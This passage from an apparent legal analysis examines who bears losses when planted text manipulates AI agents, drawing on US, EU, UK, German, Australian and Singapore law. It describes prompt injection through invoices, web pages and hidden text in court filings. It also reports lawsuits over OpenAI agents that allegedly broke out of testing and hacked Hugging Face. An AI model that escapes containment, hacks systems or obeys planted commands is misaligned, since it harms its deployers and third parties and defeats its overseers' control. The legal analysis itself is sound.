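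American courts generally enforce these caps between businesses. They have done so for decades in disputes over burglar alarms, where the customer also bought protection from thieves and the device also failed to provide it. Alarm companies charge modest fees to protect valuable property, and courts have accepted that the companies did not agree to insure it. An AI developer would likewise argue that it did not agree to insure a $600,000 payment in return for a monthly subscription fee.

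Courts do not always enforce contractual caps on liability. California's Supreme Court held in 2025, in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products*, that a contract cannot restrict damages for wilful injury. Selling an agent with a known weakness is unlikely to count as wilful injury, since the developer does not want thieves to rob its customers. Gross negligence, meaning an extreme lack of care, is a more realistic argument in states that refuse to enforce caps against it. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta Air Lines pursue a gross-negligence claim against CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update had crashed Delta's computers and led to about 7,000 cancelled flights. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the fault if it had tested the update on a single computer. A developer would risk a similar claim if it learned of a working attack on its payment agent,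 told nobody and kept selling the agent unchanged. It would have a good answer to such a claim if it had published the risk and worked on defences.

The distributor may also have a claim for breach of warranty or misrepresentation if the developer's salesperson promised that emailed documents could not manipulate the agent. Some states exempt misrepresentation from the economic loss rule. But the contract may include a clause stating that the distributor did not rely on any such promises.

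English and German law control these terms more closely. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, an English court can refuse to enforce an unreasonable liability cap in a supplier's standard business terms, although the Act exempts some international contracts. German courts also review standard terms between businesses, and they do not let a supplier use them to exclude liability for gross negligence. A European deployer gains little from either rule if it has accepted a contract governed by California law.

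Even without a cap, the distributor's decision to let the agent pay unsupervised would reduce its recovery. If a jury put 40% of the blame on the distributor, the distributor would usually recover $360,000. In many states it would recover nothing if its share of the blame exceeded half. The injured engineer does not face these limits, because she gave the agent no powers and signed no contract. The developer can argue that the warehouse operator should bear part of her loss, but neither the operator's consent to a cap nor its knowledge of the risk would count against her.

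### The Hugging Face suits

Two lawsuits filed in San Francisco in 2026 concern a developer's responsibility for its agents' actions, though nobody had manipulated the agents involved. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026), 700 agents allegedly carried out 17,600 actions over two and a half days.

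On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI, asking the court to stop the company's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The complaint, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), relies on California's computer-crime law and on section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, in force since January 2026. That section bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

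California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state wants an injunction, the return of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singled it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab".

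The suits could produce the first rulings on how far section 1714.46 reaches. The section protects a plaintiff whom the AI has harmed, so OpenAI may question whether LASST can use it when the hacked company was Hugging Face. A broad ruling would help the distributor, because a developer in California could not avoid liability by arguing that the model made the payment on its own. The developer could still blame the thief or the distributor. Rulings on what OpenAI should have foreseen might also help. OpenAI's remark about other laboratories could help either side in a product case, since a problem that every developer knows about is foreseeable, but it may also be one that no developer has learned to design out.

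The suits offer no guidance on the central issue in the invoice case. No outsider planted any text, and OpenAI was running its own agents, so no court has to divide responsibility between a developer and a deployer. Neither suit relies mainly on product liability. The state also alleges that OpenAI removed protections from its models while testing them, but this concerns the tests more than the products OpenAI sells.

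Congress could settle some of these matters by statute. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. It would also restrict contract terms that limit developers' liability to deployers. Congress has not passed the bill. More recently, Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported a bipartisan push to hold makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable, partly because of attacks by rogue agents.

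### The EU's new directive

The European Union has passed legislation that answers several questions still open in American courts. Its revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. The 1985 directive still covers older products.

The new directive defines software as a product, and its recitals (explanatory notes) include AI systems and software that customers reach through the cloud. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, any ability it has to keep learning, and relevant safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity. If the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred,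 the court presumes that it was defective. This may become important in December 2027, when the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is due to bar many software products from going on sale with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Lawyers will then dispute whether a weakness that no developer can fully remove is such a vulnerability.

Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability is also not reduced because a third party's act contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. The court can reduce the award if the injured person was at fault, but the manufacturer cannot limit its liability to that person by contract. The manufacturer has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but prompt injection is too well known for that defence to apply.

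The distributor cannot benefit from these rules, because only natural persons may claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage. The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It covers damage to property, except the product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes. It also covers the destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally. Under the recitals, neither purely financial loss nor a breach of privacy is enough on its own to support a claim.

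| Result of the planted text | American product liability | EU directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The distributor loses its own $600,000 | Usually no recovery | No claim |
| A firm's agent pays out an individual client's money | Usually no recovery; some states make exceptions in negligence | No claim for the money |
| An agent sends customers' records to a stranger | Courts disagree | No claim for the leak itself |
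| An agent deletes a person's family photographs | Uncertain, because courts disagree on whether data is property | Claim for the cost of restoring them |
| A machine injures a visiting engineer | Claim if she proves a defect | Claim if she proves a defect |

The engineer's claim would be easier in Europe, where she would not have to argue about whether software is a product. If the agent's technical complexity made the defect too difficult to prove, a court could presume the defect once she had shown that it was likely. Customers whose records leaked could also sue under EU data-protection law, which entitles people to compensation from companies that mishandle their data. They would normally bring that claim against the deployer.

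A business with a financial loss has to rely on its contract and on national tort law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have helped claimants prove fault and causation in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025 after member states and the Parliament failed to agree on it. German tort law gives limited protection against financial loss, so the distributor would often be unable to recover in tort, as under the American economic loss rule.

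## The agent as a tool whose acts are its user's own

If the insurer refuses to pay and the contract protects the developer, the distributor may ask its bank to return the $600,000. The bank will probably answer that the distributor made the payment itself. The order came through the distributor's online banking, with its credentials, from software it had set up to send such orders. On this view, an AI agent is an elaborate cheque-signing machine, and whatever it does with valid credentials is the act of whoever put it to work. For a business agent, that is the deployer, whichever employee gave it the task.

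The best argument for this view is that it lets other people rely on what the agent does. A bank or seller sees a valid login and a properly completed order, but it cannot see the email the agent processed a minute earlier. If a deployer could withdraw from an order by showing that hidden text had caused it, a cautious bank would have to phone a person before acting on any agent's order, which would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

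The tool view also spares courts the awkward questions of whether a program can consent, intend or be careless, which arose from treating the agent as an employee. The court only has to find out whose tool the agent was.

Courts have treated the acts of much simpler programs as their users' own. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), an insurer's computer backdated the reinstatement of a lapsed car policy to before the driver's accident, and a federal appeals court held the insurer to the reinstated policy. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, quotes the judges' explanation that a computer follows only the directions that people have programmed into it: "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." That explanation fits a manipulated agent less well, because whoever manipulated it supplied some of its directions.

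### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply for the reduction after his trip, but another page on the site contradicted this. The airline refused to refund the difference. It argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

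The tribunal took the airline's argument to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it remarkable. In February 2024 it held that the chatbot was just a part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Mondaq's *It Was My Chatbot Not Me* gives the total award as C$812.02.

Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation. The airline lost because the tribunal found it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Owning the chatbot would not have been enough to make the airline liable. Sookman regrets that the decision does not explain what the airline did wrong. The law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) notes that nobody seems to have given evidence about how the chatbot worked or who designed it. Sookman later added a report that the chatbot did not use AI.

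So *Moffatt* helps victims mainly by ruling out one excuse. If an agent sent customers' records to a stranger, its deployer could not answer the customers by blaming the software as if it were a separate party.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A much more senior court adopted the tool description in August 2026, in a dispute about online shopping. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet that runs on the user's computer. Comet's optional agent, the Assistant, can find products on Amazon and buy them through the user's account. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

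Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay out of customers' password-protected accounts. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's agents were not welcome. Perplexity chose not to send the marker that would have identified its agent to Amazon, and Amazon's technical blocks worked only temporarily. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and California's counterpart.

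On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity from using agents to enter Amazon's protected systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had collected. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 appeal about a company that collected people's social media accounts in one place. That company had its users' permission, but it also needed Facebook's, which Facebook had withdrawn. Judge Chesney reasoned that a shopper's permission likewise could not replace Amazon's. Perplexity appealed, and stays kept the injunction from taking effect (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

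At the appeal hearing in June, the parties mostly argued about analogies. Perplexity compared the Assistant to the Safari browser filling in a shopper's address at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had likened the Assistant to an efficient human shopper (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a court report carried by Stockopedia.

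The Ninth Circuit panel threw out the injunction on 4 August. The federal statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". This left only the user and Perplexity as parties who could have accessed Amazon's computers. Only the user's browser exchanged data with Amazon's servers. Perplexity received screenshots and sent back instructions, which the panel did not count as access. The panel concluded that the user accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help.

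*Power Ventures* did not prevent this conclusion, because the earlier court had assumed that the defendant accessed Facebook's computers and had considered only whether it had permission. The panel also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity was a hacker, its customers might be criminals for helping it, and the judges thought Congress was unlikely to have intended that. The claim under Californian law also failed, because that law's broader definition of access still concerned the person who gained or caused it.

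The panel also ruled against Amazon on the other conditions for an injunction. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that the panel considered Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued that its customers might have a worse shopping experience with the Assistant, but the judges replied that shoppers would blame the Assistant because they had chosen to use it.

The panel kept its ruling narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does, and whether a developer with more control over its agent could count as the party gaining access. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service against shoppers. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) adds that the panel judged only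 Amazon's likelihood of success, based on an early record, and that the case continues in the trial court.

Amazon asked the full court to rehear the appeal. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that the Software & Information Industry Association supported the request, arguing that the decision created "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

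### When the tool works for a thief

A bank would want to cite *Perplexity* against the distributor. If an agent's user is the one who enters Amazon's computers, the distributor would seem to have entered the bank's computers and made the payment.

Some of the reasoning carries over. An AI agent that pays invoices is not a person, just as one that buys shoes is not, and the distributor's systems may well have been the only ones to contact the bank. But the panel did not have to consider an agent that acted against its user's wishes. Perplexity's customers wanted the purchases that the Assistant made, so their wishes supplied the intention that the software lacked. The distributor, by contrast, wanted to pay its supplier and did not want to pay a thief.

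It would also be strange to cite the panel's ruling as a reason why the victim of a theft must bear the loss, because the judges read the statute narrowly partly to protect ordinary people from liability for using an agent. Whether the thief who plants the text commits unauthorised access is a separate question, which was not before the panel.

Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, criticises the panel for relying on where the software runs, because many newer agents run on the developer's servers and the user's legal position should not change when a product moves there. Wu would ask whose task the agent was carrying out. If it was the user's, the agent would count as the user's instrument, with the user's right of access, until the developer used the session for its own purposes.

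Wu had self-interested developers in mind, but the test gives a plausible answer for thieves too. An agent that sends customer files to a stranger has entirely left the deployer's errand. The invoice case is less clear, because the distributor did want the agent to pay that supplier that sum. The agent left the errand when it changed the bank details, but everything it did after that was ordinary bill payment.

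A bank cannot apply this test when an order arrives. Whether the agent was on an errand depends on the instructions inside the deployer's system, and the bank sees only the order. The case for the tool view is therefore strong only for innocent outsiders who relied on the agent. It does not help the thief, who did not rely on the agent. It also gives the developer little help, since a carpenter who cuts the wood herself can still sue the saw's manufacturer if the blade flies off.

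Banks have used contracts to make customers bear the loss from unauthorised machine signatures. In the 1970s someone forged more than $1 million of cheques bearing the machine-made signature of Perini, a construction company. The Fifth Circuit held in 1977 that Perini could not recover from the banks on which the cheques were drawn, because it had authorised them to honour its machine signature regardless of who had applied it. The judges did not need to find that the forgeries were Perini's own acts.

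### Contracts that software makes

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law in force in 49 states, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic messages without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a binding contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. Despite the name, an electronic agent is not an agent in the legal sense. The official commentary calls it a tool, and says that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own. The drafters also foresaw programs that could learn and act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition.

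Suppose a stranger plants text in a product review, and the text leads the distributor's purchasing agent to order $40,000 of printer cartridges from an honest seller. The distributor cannot avoid the contract by arguing that no human agreed to it, but it can still argue that the order was not its own act. Under the Act, an electronic record binds a person only if it was "the act of the person", and the federal E-Sign Act has a similar condition. The Act's commentary favours the seller because it treats an electronic agent's acts as those of the person using it, but the drafters had in mind programs that followed their owners' settings.

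The Act's rules on error give the distributor little more help. One rule applies when buyer and seller have agreed on a procedure to catch errors in transmission. If the distributor followed the procedure and the seller did not, the distributor can avoid the order, provided the seller would have caught the error by following it. But nothing went wrong in transmission here, since the seller received exactly what the agent sent.

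Another rule protects an individual who makes a mistake when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a website that offers no chance to correct it. She can cancel if she reports the mistake promptly, returns the goods as the seller reasonably instructs, and has not benefited from them. If a consumer's own agent orders 11, the tool view might help her, because it treats the agent's mistake as her own and so could bring it under the rule. But most shops show a confirmation page, which the agent would click through, so the rule usually wouldn't apply.

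Other errors fall under the ordinary law of mistake. A buyer can generally avoid a contract if the seller caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. If the seller of the cartridges had planted the text, the distributor would have an excellent defence. The distributor would usually have to pay an honest seller who had no reason for suspicion.

### The $600,000 payment under Article 4A

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs the payment itself, and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act does not apply to it. Suppose the distributor and its bank agreed to require a password and a one-time code for every online payment, and the distributor then gave its agent the means to supply both.

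The bank can charge the $600,000 to the distributor if the distributor authorised the order, or if agency law binds it to the order, for example through apparent authority. The tool view suggests that the distributor did authorise the order, since it gave its software the power to pay whatever account was in the supplier file. American courts generally treat a payment as authorised when a deceived employee sends it. The distributor would rather compare the order to those sent by a virus on a customer's computer, which few people would say the customer had authorised.

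But the distributor could win that argument and still bear the loss. Where a bank and its customer have agreed on a security procedure, the customer is bound even by an *unauthorised* order if two conditions hold. The procedure must be a commercially reasonable protection against such orders, and the bank must prove that it acted in good faith and followed the procedure and any written restrictions from the customer.

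Judges decide whether a bank's security procedure is commercially reasonable by considering the customer's wishes, the size and pattern of its usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers do. In 2009, thieves used stolen passwords to take about $589,000 from Patco, a construction company in Maine, over roughly a week. The bank's software had flagged the payments as high-risk, but nobody at the bank acted on the warnings. The First Circuit held in 2012 that the bank's procedure was not commercially reasonable.

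Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that held money for property buyers, lost $440,000 in 2010. It had twice turned down its bank's offer of a system that required a second person to approve every payment. In 2014 the Eighth Circuit ruled that the company had to bear the loss. A distributor that declines two-person approval so that its agent can pay without waiting would be in much the same position.

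A bank can also fail to meet the requirement of good faith, which includes observing reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. In 2011 a federal judge in Michigan ruled against Comerica because it had processed dozens of transfers within hours for Experi-Metal, a manufacturer that rarely sent any.

The distributor would therefore have a good claim if it had told the bank in writing to call before sending more than $100,000 to a new account, the bank had accepted that restriction, and the bank had not called. It would have a reasonable claim if a $600,000 payment to an unfamiliar account was far outside the distributor's usual pattern and the bank had ignored its own alerts. If the order was unauthorised and the bank cannot enforce it, the bank must refund the full sum with interest. The distributor must report the problem within 90 days to keep the interest and within a year to keep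 the claim. If the bank did everything properly, the distributor bears all $600,000. Article 4A generally puts the whole loss on one side, and a court would not divide it by fault as a jury might in a product case.

Under one more exception, the customer does not bear the loss from an unauthorised order if it proves that the order was not caused, even indirectly, by a person whom it had entrusted with its payments, or by a person who gained access to its "transmitting facilities" or got security information from a source it controlled. The agent is not a person, so its part in the payment does not rule out the exception. But the thief is a person, he caused the order, and the agent is arguably one of the facilities through which the distributor sends orders. To use the exception, the distributor would have to prove that the thief never gained access to its systems, which would contradict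 what it told its crime insurer.

The distributor might instead try to recover the money from the bank that received it, because the order named the supplier but the account belonged to someone else. Banks process these payments by account number, and Article 4A lets the receiving bank rely on the number unless it knows that the name does not match. Studco, a building-products company, lost about $559,000 after thieves sent it false bank details for a supplier. It won at trial against the credit union that held the thieves' account, but the Fourth Circuit reversed in 2025, holding that the credit union was liable only if it actually knew of the mismatch.

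### A consumer's shopping agent

Consumers have much stronger protection. Regulation E, which implements the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers electronic payments from personal bank accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. A consumer whose card or password is stolen loses at most $50 if she tells her bank within two business days of learning of the theft. If no card or password was lost or stolen, she loses nothing as long as she reports the transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it. Her carelessness does not raise these limits, she cannot waive them, and the bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

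Suppose a woman gives a shopping agent access to her bank account and asks it to buy a coat. Hidden text on a web page leads the agent to send $900 to a stranger. On the tool view, she initiated the payment herself, so Regulation E does not treat it as unauthorised. Consumers who are tricked into sending money themselves often get nothing back for this reason. If the thief instead counts as having initiated the transfer by taking control of the agent, she could recover the full $900.

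Her bank might also rely on an exclusion for transfers by a person to whom the consumer "furnished" her card, password or other means of access. In the official commentary's example, a relative or co-worker exceeds the authority the consumer gave them, and she bears the whole loss until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Software is not a person under the regulation, but the company that runs the agent is. If she gave her password to that company, the bank would say that the company made the transfer and exceeded its authority. She would answer that the thief made it, and that she never gave him any means of access.

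The better reading seems to be that the thief initiated the payment. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau treats a transfer as unauthorised when a thief tricks a consumer into revealing her password and then uses it. A thief who manipulates a consumer's agent has likewise used her means of access without her consent to the payment. This reading would put the loss on the bank even though it could not have seen the hidden text, but Congress accepted that result for stolen cards.

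British rules depend less on who initiated the payment. Since October 2024, banks in the United Kingdom have generally had to reimburse consumers, very small businesses and small charities for domestic bank transfers that a fraudster tricked them into making, up to £85,000 per claim. The distributor is probably too large to qualify. A British shopper would qualify more easily, but the scheme's definition requires the fraudster to "manipulate, deceive or persuade" the consumer into paying. In the coat example, the thief dealt only with the shopper's software.

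## Whether software can be deceived

The British reimbursement scheme and American social-engineering cover both require a thief to have deceived somebody. If only a mind can be deceived, the thief in the invoice case operated the distributor's agent, as a burglar picks a lock, rather than deceiving it. That would support the view that the agent was a compromised system and weaken the comparison with an employee who believed a lie. Computer-fraud cover still might not pay for the loss, as InComm found when callers exploited its telephone system without deceiving anyone.

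New York's highest court left open whether software can be deceived in Universal American. English, German and Australian courts have faced the question in cases about car parks, bank cards and cash machines. Most of these were criminal cases, and none binds an American court interpreting an insurance policy. But they raise the same difficulty as policy terms such as "misleading", and they show several ways around it.

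### From the car park to the Fraud Act

In 1903 an English judge, Mr Justice Buckley, defined deceiving as inducing a man to believe that something false is true. A machine believes nothing, so on this definition nobody can deceive one. The point came up in *Davies v Flackett* (1973), in which a motorist had driven out of an automatic car park without paying. Lawyers cite the case for the proposition that a machine has no mind to deceive, but caution that this may not hold under the Theft Acts, which then governed most fraud. In 2004 a court considering a suspect's extradition to Germany still said the prevailing opinion was that deceiving a machine is impossible.

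This left a gap in the law for services. Prosecutors could usually charge someone with theft for tricking a machine into handing over cash or goods. But someone who obtained a service that way, for example by entering another person's card number on an internet provider's website, might have committed no offence.

Belief mattered less than the definition suggested, even when the victim was human. Shop staff who accept a bank card often don't care whether the customer has authority to use it, because the bank has guaranteed payment. The House of Lords nevertheless treated them as deceived if they would have refused the card had they known the customer lacked authority. That reasoning is artificial, but a court could apply it to software without much difficulty.

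Parliament took a different approach in the Fraud Act 2006. Under section 2, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation to gain something or cause a loss. Section 2(5) allows a court to treat a representation as made if someone submits it to a system "designed to receive, convey or respond to communications", with or without human intervention. The *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* (2006) give the example of entering a number into a chip-and-PIN machine. The government wrote the provision broadly because it saw no sense in distinguishing a lie received only by software from one that is posted but never read.

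The offence does not require anyone to have believed the lie or lost money, so Parliament removed the need to decide whether software can be deceived. The thief commits fraud as soon as his false invoice reaches the distributor's mailbox.

A hidden command is harder to treat as a false representation, because a representation must concern fact or law and a command is neither true nor false. A prosecutor would probably argue that the command falsely implied that its writer was entitled to give it, since the Act covers implied representations.

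English civil law may have reached a similar position. Out-Law News' *Telling lies to a computer is still lying, rules High Court* reports a 2007 case in which Renault sued Fleetpro, a company that ordered cars through a discount scheme for airline pilots. Only three of its 217 orders came from people who qualified. An assistant at Renault had typed the orders into a computer, which applied the discount. Judge Richard Seymour saw "no objection in principle" to holding that someone can make a fraudulent misrepresentation to a machine acting for the claimant, provided the machine is set up to process the false information differently from the correct information.

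Renault lost anyway, because it had made a profit on every car. The judge's remarks on machines therefore did not affect the result, and a later court could depart from them. His test works well for a false bank account number, since the agent would have paid the real supplier if given the right number. It works less well for a hidden command, because there is no correct version to compare it with.

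### Germany and Australia

German law kept the requirement that fraud involve a human mistake and added a separate offence for manipulating computers. Ordinary fraud, under section 263 of the Criminal Code, requires the offender to cause or maintain an error in a person's mind. Section 263a, added in 1986, punishes someone who damages another's property by influencing the result of a data-processing operation for unlawful gain. Both basic offences carry a maximum sentence of five years.

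Two of the methods listed in Section 263a closely match the ways of manipulating an agent. "Using incorrect or incomplete data" describes a false notice of new bank details, while "other unauthorised influence" on the processing better describes a hidden command. A German prosecutor can therefore charge the thief without deciding whether he lied to the agent or took control of it.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice still uses a human comparison to interpret one of the other methods, the unauthorised use of data. It asks whether the same conduct would have deceived a clerk who checked only what the computer checks.

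Australia's High Court treated an early cash-machine case as a question of consent. In *Kennison v Daire* (1986), outlined in case notes on StudentVIP, a man closed his bank account but kept the card, then used it to withdraw $200 from a machine. He argued that the bank had consented to the withdrawal by programming the machine to pay. The judges upheld his conviction for larceny. They held that programming the machine in a way that made the fraud possible was not consent to it, and that the machine could not consent on the bank's behalf.

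The distributor could make the same argument about its agent when accusing the thief, and nobody would have to decide whether the agent believed him. The argument is much weaker against the distributor's bank, because Article 4A can bind a customer to a payment it never authorised.

New South Wales later widened the definition of "deception" in its Crimes Act to include conduct that causes a computer to make a response the person has no authority to cause. Stacklaw's *Was the man who made a bank withdrawal of 2 million* describes how prosecutors used this definition against a customer whose bank kept letting him overdraw his account. A trial court sentenced him to four and a half years in prison, but the Court of Criminal Appeal quashed his convictions in 2016 because the account terms allowed him to request payments beyond his balance, so he had authority to cause the computers' responses.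 Since the definition did not require a mind to be deceived, the dispute was about authority, the same issue on which Universal American lost its insurance claim.

### Finding a mind behind the machine

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) contains the fullest judicial discussion of what an automated system can know. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but failed to update a program that placed most of the exchange's orders. This left few orders on the exchange, and Quoine's system began forcing some customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, to buy it back at whatever price was available.

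B2C2, a trading firm, used software that normally set its prices from other people's orders. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had added a fallback price so that the software could keep running if there were no such orders. The fallback was 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine, which ran the exchange, cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

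Quoine relied on the law of mistake, under which a court may set aside a contract if one side made a fundamental mistake and the other knew of it. But no human on either side had known that the trades were happening. Because both sides' programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, the majority looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he had meant to exploit the mistake. They found that he had not, so the contracts stood.

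This method is hard to apply to a language model. Boonen chose the fallback price, and a court could ask him why. But nobody at the developer wrote a rule telling the agent to obey a line hidden in an invoice. That behaviour resulted from training on large amounts of text, so no programmer had a reason for it that a court could examine.

*Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on Singapore's law of mistake after the trial in *Quoine*, describes deterministic software as giving the same output for the same input by applying pre-programmed rules. Engineers can remove most of the randomness from a language model's output, so that it nearly always responds to the same input in the same way, but it still won't make a particular payment by applying a written rule. The trial judge in *Quoine* anticipated some of this, remarking that the law would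 need to develop for artificial intelligence that could be said "to have a mind of its own".

A court could rely instead on what the developer knew in general. The majority did not expect programmers to foresee every detail of a mistake, and every developer of agents knows that planted text can redirect an agent. This knowledge is relevant to whether the developer was careless, but it does not show that a particular invoice deceived the agent or anyone else.

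The deployer's state of mind gives a clearer answer. In *Quoine*, the customers who overpaid had assumed that the exchange would work properly, and the majority classed this as a mistake about how the system would operate, not about the terms of the trades. The distributor likewise assumed that its agent would pay only real suppliers. It never saw the invoice and had no belief about it, so by analogy its mistake was about how its software would operate, not about what the thief claimed.

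The same judgment helps the honest seller of the printer cartridges. The majority saw no reason to undo a contract when a buyer accepts a seller's offer because of a third party's falsehood, if the seller knew nothing about it. But if the seller learned before the sale that such text was causing the orders, and kept accepting them to profit from the mistake, its knowledge would count against it.

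Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. His test was what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened, and any trader would have recognised a serious computer error. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". His approach suits a trained model better because it doesn't require finding a programmer who intended the result. A court can ask how a competent person would have understood the text the agent processed, which is close to what German judges do with their imaginary clerk.

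### False statements and commands

The imaginary clerk also helps distinguish two kinds of prompt injection. In the first, the planted text makes a false claim that a careful clerk might believe, such as a notice that a supplier has changed banks. In the second, it gives a command that works only because the model mistakes material it should consult for orders it should follow. We can often tell them apart by supposing that the text is true. If the supplier really had changed banks, paying the new account would have been correct. But an instruction to ignore the company's payment rules would not justify the payment even if it came from the supplier, because a supplier has no right to give it.

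Text can be a statement or a command whether or not it is hidden. A thief can put a false notice in invisible type or print a command where anyone could read it.

There is a good case for calling it deception when an agent is given false information and intrusion when it is given a command. An agent that stores a false account number and then sends a payment to it has handled its information properly, but the information was wrong, as it would be for a deceived clerk. A command is closer to malicious code. This classification doesn't require deciding whether software has beliefs, because it depends on how a person would have reacted. It also roughly matches the distinction insurers make between social-engineering and computer-fraud cover.

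One serious objection is that a command usually contains a lie about where it came from, which English law may treat as interference with a computer. LCCSA's *Yarimaka v Governor of HM Prison Brixton* (2002) summarises a ruling that causing a computer to record information as coming from A, when it came from B, affects that information's reliability under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. One forged sender's name could therefore support both a fraud charge and a charge under the Act. Another serious objection is that people also obey false commands, as Medidata's staff did.

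The experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest another problem. If a model responds more to a passage's style than to its plausibility, a false notice may succeed for reasons unrelated to its content. A clerk might have believed the notice, but that would not be why the agent acted on it. No policy mentions an imaginary clerk, either, so even with this classification, a false statement that reached only software would not satisfy wording such as "misleading of an Employee".

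An invoice might state, in ordinary type, that the distributor's finance director has approved a new account and waived the usual confirmation call. The payment would be proper if this were true, so the text looks like a false statement. A tired clerk might believe it, though a careful one would wonder why the director's approval appeared on a supplier's invoice. An AI agent that skips the call may have accepted a false report of the director's decision, which is close to deception. It may instead have processed the words as though the director had given the instruction directly, which is close to intrusion. An investigator couldn't tell from the invoice alone which explanation is right.

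The distinction seems like a sound starting point, as long as courts look at what caused the payment and not just at whether the thief wrote "our account has changed" or "change our account".

### Hidden instructions in a Connecticut court

An American judge has described prompt injection at some length in a case that involved no stolen money. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) reports the Connecticut Superior Court's 6 August order in *Elliot v. New York Bariatric Group*. The plaintiff, who had no lawyer, used tiny white text in his court filings to instruct any AI system reading them to agree with him and to treat a clerk's earlier ruling as an error.

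After the court warned him about concealed text and ordered him to explain himself, he filed more hidden messages, including one on the morning of the hearing that began "hi:)". He said he had been auditing the court's AI systems as a dutiful citizen and that the later messages were a joke, but the judge did not believe him.

The court does not use AI to review filings, so the text had no effect on any ruling. The judge held that the attempt was wrong in itself and called it "a serious litigation abuse". He barred the plaintiff from filing electronically but let him continue the case on paper. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) reports that this is believed to be the first such sanction in an American court.

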